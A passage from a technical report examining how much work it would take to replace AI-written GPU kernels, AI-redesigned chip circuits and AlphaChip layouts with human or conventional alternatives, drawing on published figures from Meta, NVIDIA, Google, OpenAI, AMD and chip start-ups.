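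Each profile covers one batch size, and the researchers sorted the kernels by name, which is only approximate. Their recommendation model is also generic, while Meta's models contain custom operators and went through much longer searches, so the 9.4% is a poor guide to what Meta would lose.

### Which kernels to rewrite first

A few operators usually take up most of the running time. In the traffic that Yang and colleagues used to build Alibaba's benchmark, five of the 30 operators account for about 64% of the weighted GPU time, and ten account for about 80%. The top five are two attention operators, two mixture-of-experts operators and one matrix multiplication. They have 86 of the benchmark's 440 shapes, so a team could cover most of the GPU time by handling about a fifth of the shapes. The percentages leave out operators that are not in the benchmark, so the share of all GPU time is somewhat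 lower.

But the operator that takes the most time isn't always the most urgent one. By the formula above, if an attention kernel takes 36% of the running time and a good library version is 5% slower, the substitution adds only 1.8% to the total. If a minor operator takes 3% of the time and its substitute takes five times as long, the substitution adds 12%. The team should therefore time the available substitutes first and rank the kernels by f(s − 1). For a language model, this will often put an obscure operator ahead of attention.

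### A rough estimate of the labour

Meta's test of KernelEvolve covered 160 operators on three platforms, or 480 combinations. If a specialist needed one to ten working days to write and test a kernel for each combination by hand, all 480 would take 480 to 4,800 working days, or 2 to 20 person-years at 240 working days a year.

This is an illustrative estimate, and the time per kernel is its least certain part. Meta's estimate of two to eight weeks per kernel would give 20 to 80 person-years, but it applies to kernels that experts optimise thoroughly. Many of the 160 operators are as simple as addition or cosine, and the lower range is more realistic for kernels that only have to work.

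Much of this work would also be unnecessary. PyTorch already has these operators for NVIDIA and AMD chips, and the generated versions are not always better. *KernelEvolve* shows searches for six of the operators. The best addition kernel ran at only 0.70 times the speed of PyTorch's version, and the division kernel ran at about the same speed as PyTorch's. Under the same assumptions, writing only the 160 MTIA kernels by hand would take one person between eight months and nearly seven years.

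However, the 480 combinations are a test set, not a list of what Meta runs. The company has over 8,000 kernels in Triton alone, including ones people wrote. Replacing a large part of them would take much longer than the estimate.

Kernel work is at least easy to divide among people. Ten specialists could do 20 person-years of work in two years, if a company could find that many. By then, at the pace Meta describes, new hardware would have arrived and some of the kernels would need redesigning.

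### How long experts take over an attention kernel

The reference list in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) dates the original FlashAttention paper to 2022, the second version to 2023, the third to 2024 and the fourth to 2026. The third was for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and the fourth for Blackwell. These dates show roughly how often users got a new version, but not how many people worked on each or for how long, so they can't replace the assumptions in the estimate above.

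Specialists could not just recompile the old attention kernel for the new Blackwell chip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Blackwell doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but improved other units less, so the exponentials in attention became a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 approximates exponentials with polynomials to avoid waiting for the slow unit. It also reorganises how its operations overlap. According to *AVO* (2026), a paper about using agents to improve such kernels, making FlashAttention-4 faster takes deep hardware expertise and repeated debugging and profiling.

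A team that loses confidence in an AI-written attention kernel can go back to the specialists' version, if it has kept it, instead of writing a replacement. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote attention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell, with FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 as the standards for correct output and speed. The Blackwell kernel has about 10,200 lines, which would take a week or more to read at 200 lines an hour, but engineers can stop using it without reading it. The agent's kernels accept the same inputs as the FlashAttention-3 kernel in vLLM, so engineers can put the established kernel back without changing the code around it. The agent aimed to at least match the established kernels, so switching back would lose any gains beyond that.

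Engineers can also choose between implementations on Blackwell. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents a version, written in an extension of Triton, that was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 test cases. Engineers who doubt one implementation can use the other or compare their outputs. But the newer one follows FlashAttention-4's overall design, so a mistake in that design could affect both.

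A kernel with an established name may still contain AI-written code. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, which adapts the kernel to four-bit numbers, discloses that generative AI helped develop the code. The author reviewed the generated material. A team that wants a fallback free of a particular AI's work will have to check the history of the exact version it plans to use, and may need to go back to an older release.

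### Chips without a full set of human-written kernels

An AI-written kernel is hardest to replace when it is the first kernel for an operator on a proprietary chip. There is no earlier version to restore, and vendor libraries for other chips can't be used. The fallback is usually to run the operator on a CPU.

MapId, an operator in Meta's ads models, shows how losing an AI-written kernel can affect speed. It turns large ID numbers into small ones by finding each ID's position in a sorted list. If the list is 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, then 300 becomes 3, and an unknown ID such as 999 becomes 0. Meta's MTIA v2i chip doesn't support five of the PyTorch operations MapId needs, so without the kernel, PyTorch runs those steps on the CPU and waits for the results. With a batch size of 50,000, MapId took 8.1 milliseconds with the CPU fallback and 2.0 with the AI-written kernel. With a batch size of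 2,000, the CPU fallback was slightly faster. On the newer MTIA v3, which supports more operations, MapId with the AI-written kernel was at most 1.36 times as fast as MapId without it.

A slowdown like this may be tolerable for one operator, but Meta's models use many, and the CPUs inside its accelerator servers are too weak to run them all. Meta would then need separate data-preparation servers, and the network alone would add 10 to 20 milliseconds. *KernelEvolve* reports a 99th-percentile response time of 97 milliseconds with such servers. Meta wants responses in under 100 milliseconds, which leaves only about 3 milliseconds for any other slowdown.

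MapId would not be hard to write by hand. The AI-written kernel finds each ID with a binary search, which halves the list at every step, and any programmer could write one for an ordinary processor. Following the rules of the MTIA chip is harder. Hammond and colleagues note, for example, that it rejects memory reads that do not start at a multiple of 32 bytes. A person rewriting the kernel would also have to notice that its search always takes 20 steps, which is enough for only about a million IDs.

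Rewriting an entire set of kernels by hand would take much longer. Under the assumptions above, one person would need 2 to 20 years to replace the kernels for the 481 operators that Meta's TritorX covered on MTIA, even though they run on only one type of chip. Engineers could work from PyTorch's documentation, its CPU version of each operator and more than 20,000 tests, none of which depend on the AI. PyTorch's ordinary compiler can also generate some kernels for the chip.

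Because TritorX's kernels do not call other PyTorch operators, engineers can replace them one at a time without breaking others. To save work, they could then build complicated operators from simple ones they have already replaced, which TritorX does not allow. These would be slower than dedicated kernels but would still run on the chip.

In the meantime, a company with enough spare GPUs could move its models to them, since established kernels exist for GPUs. Hammond and colleagues report that MTIA reduces the total cost of running recommendation models by 44% compared with GPUs, so the same work would cost about 1.8 times as much on GPUs.

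## Circuits rewritten by AI

AI systems have also redesigned circuits inside the chips that run such kernels. NVIDIA has shipped thousands of circuits designed with reinforcement learning, Google has put a change by AlphaEvolve into a TPU design, and OpenAI has used its models to rework circuits in its own chip and in AMD's. In most of these cases, engineers had an earlier circuit or could get one from ordinary design software. Until tape-out, they can use that circuit instead, losing mainly area and power.

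### How RTL becomes gates

An engineer can make a chip add two numbers in every clock cycle by writing one line of Verilog, `sum <= a + b`. Synthesis software then turns that line into a network of logic gates. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts for gates and one-bit stores. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, NVIDIA has to redesign about 2,500 to 3,000 cells whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process.

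Engineers judge the circuit by its power, performance and area, or PPA. Performance depends on the slowest path, because a signal has to get from one register to the next within a clock cycle. If the slowest path takes half a nanosecond, the clock can run at 2 GHz at most. A smaller circuit leaves room for more circuits on the chip and usually draws less power.

Making a circuit faster can conflict with making it smaller. When a path is too slow, the synthesis software can use larger gates, duplicate a gate that drives many others, or insert buffers to strengthen a signal, all of which take up space. The same RTL therefore produces a larger circuit for a fast clock than for a slow one. A claim that a new circuit is 15% smaller means little unless the new circuit is also as fast as the old one.

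Synthesis software mostly leaves the larger design choices in the RTL unchanged, such as how many cycles a multiplication takes and which operations share a multiplier. Engineers used to improve these choices by hand.

### Adders designed by reinforcement learning

Adding two binary numbers is slow mainly because of carries. At each position, the two input bits may create a carry (g = 1, when both bits are 1) or pass on a carry from the right (p = 1, when exactly one bit is 1). An adder combines these values for neighbouring groups of positions:

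g = g_high OR (p_high AND g_low)

p = p_high AND p_low

So the combined group sends out a carry if its upper half creates one, or if its lower half creates one and the upper half passes it on. The adder can combine the groups in many arrangements, as long as it keeps them in order. For four positions, working from right to left takes three combining units and three steps. A fourth unit, which combines the top two positions separately, cuts this to two steps. For 64 positions, the right-to-left arrangement needs 63 units and 63 steps, while Sklansky's 1960 arrangement needs 192 units but only six steps.

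There are far too many other arrangements to try them all. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, trained neural networks at NVIDIA to search for good ones. A network starts from one of the two arrangements above and adds or removes one unit at a time. After each change, the system does the following:

1. A fixed procedure adds any units that the new arrangement lacks, so that it still computes the right sum.
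2. Ordinary software turns the arrangement into gates and optimises them for four different speed targets.
3. The network receives two rewards, one for the reduction in area and one for the reduction in delay.

From these rewards, the network learns to predict how much area and delay each possible change will eventually save. It then picks the change with the highest value:

value = w_area × Q_area + w_delay × Q_delay

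The Qs are the predicted savings, and the engineers set the weights w. Roy and colleagues used 15 different weightings to get adders ranging from small to fast.

Running synthesis after every change took a lot of computation. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that training for 64-bit adders took over 32,000 GPU hours. Roy and colleagues also tried scoring adders with a simple formula for area and delay, which took less computation but failed. The networks found designs that scored very well on the formula, but after synthesis, Sklansky's design could be both smaller and faster than those.

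With synthesis in the loop, the 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less area than earlier designs at the same delay, and the 32-bit adders up to 16.0% less. These largest savings came at strict speed targets. For most speed targets, the 32-bit adders saved only 2% to 8%.

NVIDIA reports that its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is one copy of a circuit, and NVIDIA does not say how many different designs there are or how much of the chip they occupy. NVIDIA has since explored using generative models to design the same kind of circuit.

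The best arrangements are irregular and hard to explain, but easy to replace. Engineers could use Sklansky's design or another from a textbook, or write `a + b` and let the synthesis software choose an adder from its library. NVIDIA's best adder is 25% smaller than the software's at the same delay, so switching to the software's would make the adder about a third larger.

### AlphaEvolve's circuits in Google's TPUs

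In Google's first published case, Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and the goal was to reduce its area and power further. AlphaEvolve found a modest, simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google has not published the code, but multiplication illustrates how a circuit can have too many bits. The largest product of two 8-bit numbers is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If the code reserves 18 bits for it, two of them are always zero.

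TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU. However, ordinary synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, independently found the same improvement. Going back to the old Verilog should therefore have almost no effect on the finished chip, because the tools would remove the extra bits anyway.

Google has said less about what may be a second circuit. In the May 2026 announcement by Novikov and colleagues, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described an AlphaEvolve design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. Google has not named the block, given area or power figures, or explained how engineers checked the design. It has also not explicitly said that this circuit is different from the first, though "counterintuitive" would be an odd description of deleting unused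 bits.

If the design replaced an older circuit, engineers could restore the old one. As with the Borg rule, they would need to understand the new design only if they wanted to adapt it, for instance to a new number format. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a regular tool for optimising TPU designs, so Google may be using more such circuits than it has described.

### OpenAI's changes to its own chip

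Jalapeño is OpenAI's first custom chip, built to run models rather than train them. OpenAI did the core design, with some help from Broadcom, and began testing the chip in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI gave details of how its models had changed the chip's circuits. Engineers had started using the models for this work in early 2025, with o3-mini.

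The OpenAI team estimates that the changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which operates on many numbers in parallel, and by about 10% in the matrix unit. Much of the saving came from the circuits that add and multiply floating-point numbers. In the vector unit, the models also searched for hardware that several operations could share and for better ways to divide a calculation into pipeline stages. Each stage takes one clock cycle and stores its result for the next, so a better division can reduce the storage needed.

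OpenAI gives two examples from the matrix unit. A redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used about 15% less area but still took two cycles.

These figures cover blocks of the chip and leave out its memory arrays. OpenAI does not say how much of the chip the two units occupy. If their standard cells made up 30% of the chip, the changes would have reduced its area by roughly 3% to 4%.

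OpenAI says the changes worked in the manufactured chips. This is good evidence that the circuits function, but the savings are estimates, because nobody built a Jalapeño without the changes for comparison. Analysts at SemiAnalysis ran a benchmark on the chip in OpenAI's lab and concluded that claims of AI speeding up chip design are real. But their benchmark measured the whole chip, so it can't separate the AI's contribution from that of a strong engineering team and, as they note, a lot of money.

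*Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying he doesn't think any of the models' optimisations were beyond human designers. He says the experts often had the same idea on their list but would have needed another month to get to it. If he is right, OpenAI's engineers could recover most of the savings themselves, provided the schedule had room for the extra work.

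### OpenAI's work on AMD's chips

OpenAI's claims about AMD are larger but less detailed. It reports that the model improved power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14% on circuits for AMD's flagship GPU, compared with versions that engineers had already heavily optimised. The model rewrote the SystemVerilog code for circuits that calculate, move data or control other circuits. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and added others to its files for future versions. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU.

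The "up to 14%" improvement is the best result, and OpenAI does not explain how it combines power, performance and area into one number. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* points out that OpenAI also does not name the model used.

According to OpenAI, the model used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip design tools, to check that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. OpenAI does not say whether it did this by formal proof or by simulation. Engineers who no longer trusted the model would have to repeat the checks on the final files, which is much less work than redesigning the circuits. But they would need to know how to run the tools, and OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to run them too.

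OpenAI describes the GPU work as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD's engineers might therefore need a year to match it by hand, compared with the month Brockman mentioned for Jalapeño. Both figures are company estimates given without a record of hours.

### Tests on two small processors

OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors based on RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions. The first task was to rewrite the existing RTL so that the processor could complete more instructions per second:

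instructions per second = instructions per cycle × cycles per second

For example, a processor that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 MHz executes 200 million instructions per second. A redesign that completes 0.8 per cycle at 300 MHz executes 240 million, which makes it 20% faster despite its lower clock speed.

The evaluator simulated each design on workloads the model had not seen and estimated its clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. Designs that failed a correctness check or took up more than 16 times the original area scored zero. The best design for each processor scored 1.0. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on average for both processors when each model could use roughly 112,000 tokens per run.

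In the second task, the models had to design the processor themselves from written requirements and templates for its connections to the rest of the system. For both processors, all five models scored higher on this task than on improving existing code.

OpenAI plausibly attributes part of the difference to features of the original, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that do little for speed in the test and that a model starting afresh could omit. The area limit was very generous, and the evaluator did not check timing after physical synthesis. A production team could not ignore any of this, so the result does not show that models design better production circuits from scratch. It may still encourage companies to try, and they would then have no earlier RTL for the new circuit.

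### Processors that agents designed from scratch

Start-ups already claim to have designed processors with AI. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent built by their company, Verkor. The agent produced the RTL and layout of a simple RISC-V processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The processor reached an estimated 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and its benchmark score was similar to that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

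The agent tested its design against Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator, as the reference. In one test, the processor jumped to a new place in the program but still executed an instruction it had already fetched from the old place, which put a wrong value in a register. The agent compared the register with Spike's, traced the error to the logic that should have cancelled the instruction, and proposed a fix.

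It also made odd mistakes. For instance, it once assumed that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would mean a shorter path through the circuit, as if the code were software. Krishna and colleagues still consider experienced human architects critical. No factory could make their chip as it stands, because they designed it with ASAP7, a set of research design rules that does not match any real manufacturing process.

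*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges some observers' point that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. The newer agent therefore worked on a less familiar design, an accelerator for a method of compressing a language model's working memory. The work took about 80 hours.

Architect Labs, another start-up, says its AI produced an accelerator called Redwood in less than two weeks, including the RTL, tests, drivers and kernels. Redwood runs at 250 MHz on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to act as different circuits. The company claims 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano with about 47% less power, but Buntz (2026) explains in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that these figures are projections for a chip that nobody has made.

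In November 2026, the same company presented Frostbite, a processor with a new instruction set. The company's agents designed the instructions, compiler and circuits together, while people chose the target workloads and criteria. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that the processor did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core across 25 workloads. On the 15 workloads that the agents had not used for tuning, the figure was 3.83, with individual results from 1.15 to 23.12. The company has not named the core it used for comparison, and all the figures predate manufacturing.

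Frostbite's estimates changed a lot during the project. The clock speed fell from 800 MHz after synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout. According to IT之家's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*, the early power estimates were off by as much as 250% before the agents corrected the model behind them. Measurements from a manufactured chip could differ from the current estimates too.

### Putting the earlier circuit back before tape-out

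NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and AMD usually have a functional replacement available for the circuits they have changed. Engineers can restore the old RTL from their archive, add any fixes made since, and rerun synthesis. They can also run equivalence checking on the old and new versions, and if the proof succeeds with tools they trust, they may decide to keep the AI's version.

If they do switch back, the block grows by more than the percentage that the AI saved, because the saving refers to the larger original:

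| Circuit | Area saved by AI | Growth after switching back |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | 10% | 11% |
| Jalapeño's vector unit | 13% | 15% |
| NVIDIA's best 64-bit adder, compared with the design software's | 25% | 33% |
| Roy and colleagues' 64-bit adder, best case | 30.2% | 43% |

The adders grow most, but each is a tiny part of a chip, so the Jalapeño figures, which cover whole units, matter more. If the two units' standard cells made up 30% of the chip, restoring the old circuits would enlarge it by about 3% to 5%. The company would get fewer chips from each wafer, and each chip would probably use somewhat more power.

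Jalapeño's new multiplier would be harder to replace than its new adder. The old multiplier delivers its result one cycle later, so engineers would also have to adjust the circuits that use the result, or restore the whole unit as it was before the change. A simple equivalence check that compares the outputs in every cycle would also report a mismatch, even if both multipliers calculate correctly.

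Switching back also gets harder as tape-out approaches. A block that grows by 15% may no longer fit in its place on the chip, and its neighbours then have to move. Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of chip design, because it undoes finished work and can introduce new bugs. A team that has doubts early can switch back fairly easily, but a team that does so a few days before tape-out may have to delay the chip. After tape-out, restoring the RTL helps only later chips.

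### When there is no earlier circuit

When agents design a processor from scratch, engineers have no earlier RTL to restore, but they may be able to use another processor instead. Verkor's processor follows the RISC-V standard, so PicoRV32 or Ibex could replace it. Engineers would have to adapt the memory connections and might lose speed, but programs written for the standard instructions would still run.

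Frostbite would be much harder to replace. Programs compiled for its instruction set cannot run on any other processor, and its developers write them in Vine, a language from another start-up. A team that stopped using the chip would need a conventional processor and would have to recompile or rewrite its software. Architect Labs plans to publish the RTL, which would let outsiders inspect the design, but rebuilding it by hand would still be a major project. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. Frostbite is far smaller, but its architecture is also unfamiliar.

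When there is no older circuit to compare with a new one, engineers can try to prove that the new circuit meets a specification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed AI agents to build and verify a small system, from the application down to the circuit, in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The design went to tape-out on a shared manufacturing run for small projects. Earlier systems with comparable proofs took expert teams years, so AI agents may make such proofs a practical way to check circuits without predecessors.

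Architect Labs generated more than 800,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify Frostbite's 31 hardware blocks. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about two years of full-time work to read it all. Lean can check the proofs without a human reader, but the proofs depend on the specification, which Frostbite's agents also wrote, and someone still has to confirm that it describes the processor the company wanted.

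## Chip layout by reinforcement learning

After synthesis software turns a chip's RTL into gates, engineers have to decide where to place the chip's components. AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning method, makes some of these decisions, and Google has used its layouts in three generations of TPUs. Researchers disagree sharply about whether these layouts are better than those from ordinary software. The answer largely determines what Google would lose by giving up AlphaChip.

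### What AlphaChip places

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and compute units, and AlphaChip works on one block at a time. Each block has a netlist, which lists its components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, and a block can contain millions of them. AlphaChip decides where to place the macros, which are much larger ready-made parts, mainly memory arrays. A block may contain a few hundred of them.

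*DiversePlace* (2026), a paper on a newer placement method, notes that the positions of macros strongly constrain the later placement of standard cells, the routing of wires and the timing of signals. There are also far too many possible arrangements to try them all. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that made chip layout by reinforcement learning famous, gives a figure of more than 10^2,500 arrangements for 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells, compared with 10^360 for the board game Go.

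### How AlphaChip learns to place them

AlphaChip builds a layout in five steps:

1. Ordinary software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid.

2. A neural network reads the netlist as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. It computes a list of numbers for each edge from the two nodes at its ends, then updates each node from the average of its edges. After several rounds, a macro's numbers reflect what it is connected to.

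3. Starting with the largest macro, the network gives every grid cell a probability. A mask rules out cells where the macro would not fit or would make the area too dense. The program picks a cell, fixes the macro there and moves on to the next one.

4. Once all the macros are in place, the program positions the clusters of standard cells as if springs connected them. Connected clusters attract each other, and overlapping ones repel each other.

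5. The program scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

The score, or reward, is:

reward = −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

The wires have not been routed at this stage, so the program estimates their length. For each connection, it draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the points to be joined and adds the rectangle's width and height. If a wire must join points at (2, 3), (7, 5) and (4, 9), the rectangle is 5 wide and 6 high, and the estimate is 11. Congestion measures how much of the wiring space is used in the most crowded tenth of grid cells. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

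This reward only approximates what engineers want, a fast chip that uses little power. Commercial design software can measure speed and power use, but may take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, says that training takes hundreds of thousands of examples. Even at ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations run one after another would take about 114 years.

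The network also gets no reward until it has placed the last macro. In a block with 300 macros, it makes 300 decisions and receives a single reward that doesn't show which of them were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing so many attempts because of this.

Pre-training reduces this problem. Before working on a new block, AlphaChip trains on earlier ones. In the *Nature* paper, this pre-training used 20 blocks and took 48 hours. AlphaChip then trains on the new block for up to six hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six.

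After AlphaChip places the macros, commercial software places the standard cells individually. Conventional tools build the power grid and clock network, route the wires and correct signals that arrive late.

### How the layouts look

Human designers usually line up macros in rows, often along the edges of a block, and leave an open area for the standard cells. AlphaChip's layouts tend to look more scattered because its reward doesn't favour straight rows.

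Some of the scatter may come from AlphaChip's grid. AlphaChip puts the centre of each macro at the centre of a grid cell, which can push small macros apart and break up the space for standard cells. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) shows an older public test circuit for which the reinforcement-learning layout needed wires about 60% longer than the layout from RePlAce, an academic placement program that uses no machine learning. However, an odd-looking layout can still be efficient, so engineers have to measure its efficiency.

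### Google's case for AlphaChip

The *Nature* paper compares AlphaChip with human designers on five TPU blocks. The timing columns give the delay of the latest signal in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second:

| Block | Wire length compared with human layout | Latest signal, human | Latest signal, AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3% | 136 | 84 |
| 2 | −6.1% | 75 | 59 |
| 3 | +0.3% | 18 | 11 |
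| 4 | −2.3% | 58 | 52 |
| 5 | −3.7% | 107 | 68 |

Compared with the human layout, AlphaChip improved the timing of the latest signal in every block but shortened the wires in only three. The total delay of all late signals was worse in blocks 2, 3 and 5. These results are respectable but less decisive than the paper's claim to match or beat people "in all key metrics".

A blind test inside Google in May 2020 is better evidence. The engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then by two commercial programs. AlphaChip beat one program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3; it beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. The researchers do not name the programs because the vendors'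 licences forbid public comparisons.

Google then put the layouts into its chips:

| Chip | Tape-out or adoption | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose processor | March 2024 | 7 |

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that wires in AlphaChip's layouts were shorter than those in layouts by the company's own TPU designers, by an average of 3.2% on TPU v5e and 6.2% on Trillium. These figures date from 2024 and don't cover chips after Trillium. If they include only the blocks for which Google chose AlphaChip's layout, they leave out blocks where people did better.

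Google has strong commercial reasons to pick the best layout for each block. Goldie and colleagues say it took them a long time to persuade the TPU team to use AlphaChip's layouts, even after the measurements favoured them. MediaTek, a large chip designer, has extended the method for its own chips.

### The objections and Google's reply

Outsiders could not repeat the *Nature* experiments, because Google did not release the TPU blocks or all of the code. Markov criticizes the paper for giving results for only five blocks, not saying who the human designers were or how hard they tried, and excluding the 48 hours of pre-training from its claim of layouts in under six hours. He also considers the method outdated because it places macros one by one, while other programs can move many at once.

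Markov relied on two re-evaluations, one by other Google researchers and one published in 2023 by a team at the University of California, San Diego. Both found that AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout and, early on, some that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a layout that no single change can improve.

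Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not tested AlphaChip properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, collected training data with 26 parallel jobs instead of 512, stopped training too soon and used designs for older manufacturing processes. They also said that a Google committee had declined to publish the other study because the data did not support its conclusions. They pointed out that Markov co-wrote that study, which his article did not disclose, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

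A researcher whom Google had dismissed sued the company, alleging fraud in the AlphaChip work. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegation and cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator stated that the researcher had said he had no evidence for his suspicion.

*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as saying there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum resolves none of the main objections, because it adds results for only one more TPU block, which outsiders cannot examine.

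### The 2025 retest

The San Diego team repeated its study to answer these complaints in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The team started from the pre-trained AlphaChip weights that Google released in 2024, used 256 data-collection jobs, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest and included designs for a 7-nanometre process. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the revised study in December 2025.

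They completed every layout with the same commercial software and measured the routed wires. The table shows the results for the three open-source processor designs in an academic 7-nanometre process, compared with AlphaChip's layouts:

| Source of the layout | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | +16% | −27% | −10% |
| Simulated annealing | −13% | −18% | −1% |
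| RePlAce | −10% | −24% | −4% |
| Cadence's commercial placer | −17% | −31% | −15% |

Cadence's placer also produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in the six tests with older processes, and lower total signal delay in six of the nine tests. AlphaChip did better than annealing on timing in six of the nine, but its advantages were small for the computing it used. For BlackParrot in a 45-nanometre process, AlphaChip took 64 hours, which would cost roughly $2,100 at the study's cloud prices. Annealing took 11 hours and cost about $36. Cadence's placer took 20 minutes, but its licence would be an additional cost.

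Cheng and colleagues also tested whether AlphaChip's reward predicts the quality of the finished circuit. They ranked 30 layouts of Ariane by reward and by final measurements. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but below 0.10 for both measures of timing. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in the earlier study that machine learning often succeeds with weak proxies. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the final layouts in this study were worse.

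Google could still dispute the retest's findings. AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks, and nobody outside Google can test it on those. The main comparison also used AlphaChip's original method for placing clusters of standard cells, although Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace. Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out because they wanted to assess the claims in the *Nature* paper.

The evidence from public chip designs clearly favours conventional software. The only evidence on TPUs comes from Google, and it favours AlphaChip. These findings could both be correct if training on earlier TPUs helps mainly with later TPUs. Commercial placers may also have been weaker on TPU blocks in 2020 than they would be today.

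Research from 2026 does not settle the matter. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposes learning the reward from human layouts, partly because wire length doesn't account for factors experts consider, such as power delivery. *See it to Place it* uses models that process both images and text to improve layouts, but it measures success by estimated wire length. A test on modern TPU blocks with current commercial software would be much more useful, and only Google could arrange it.

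### What layout by hand means

No one places every component of a modern block by hand. The MemPool Group block has 324 macros and over 2.5 million standard cells. At ten seconds per cell, one person working full time would need about three and a half years to place the cells once.

Human designers therefore position the macros and let software do the rest. They send a layout to the design software, wait for its measurements, and move some macros or change the software's settings. Sometimes they ask the RTL designers to change the circuit because no layout will make it fast enough. Mirhoseini and colleagues say this takes months of work. If each evaluation takes 72 hours, an engineer testing one layout at a time could try only 14 in six weeks.

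The experts in Cheng and colleagues' study spent less than 12 hours on each design. They only had to produce one good placement for a finished circuit, while designers at a company have to meet every requirement for a chip that may still be changing. Google's estimate probably includes much of that extra work, some of which would be needed whatever the placement method.

The design software that engineers use may also contain machine learning. Synopsys sells DSO.ai, which uses reinforcement learning to search for good settings for its design tools, and Cadence sells a similar product called Cerebrus. These products mostly automate the cycle of changing a setting, running the tools and checking the result, which they can do for synthesis and routing as well as placement.

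A company that distrusts AlphaChip need not distrust these products, since different teams built them from different data. But to get a layout free of learned components, it would have to find out what each tool contains. Commercial tools are closed source, and Goldie and colleagues say that a recent placer could have been based on AlphaChip.

An older version of a commercial placer is one option. Cheng and colleagues ran the 2019 version of Cadence's placer, which predates AlphaChip's publication, on the 7-nanometre Ariane design, and its wires were still 13% shorter than AlphaChip's. Open-source programs are another option. The study's annealing code is public and gives the same layout each time it runs with the same settings, so others can check a result independently. AlphaChip's training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same machine with the same circuit and settings.

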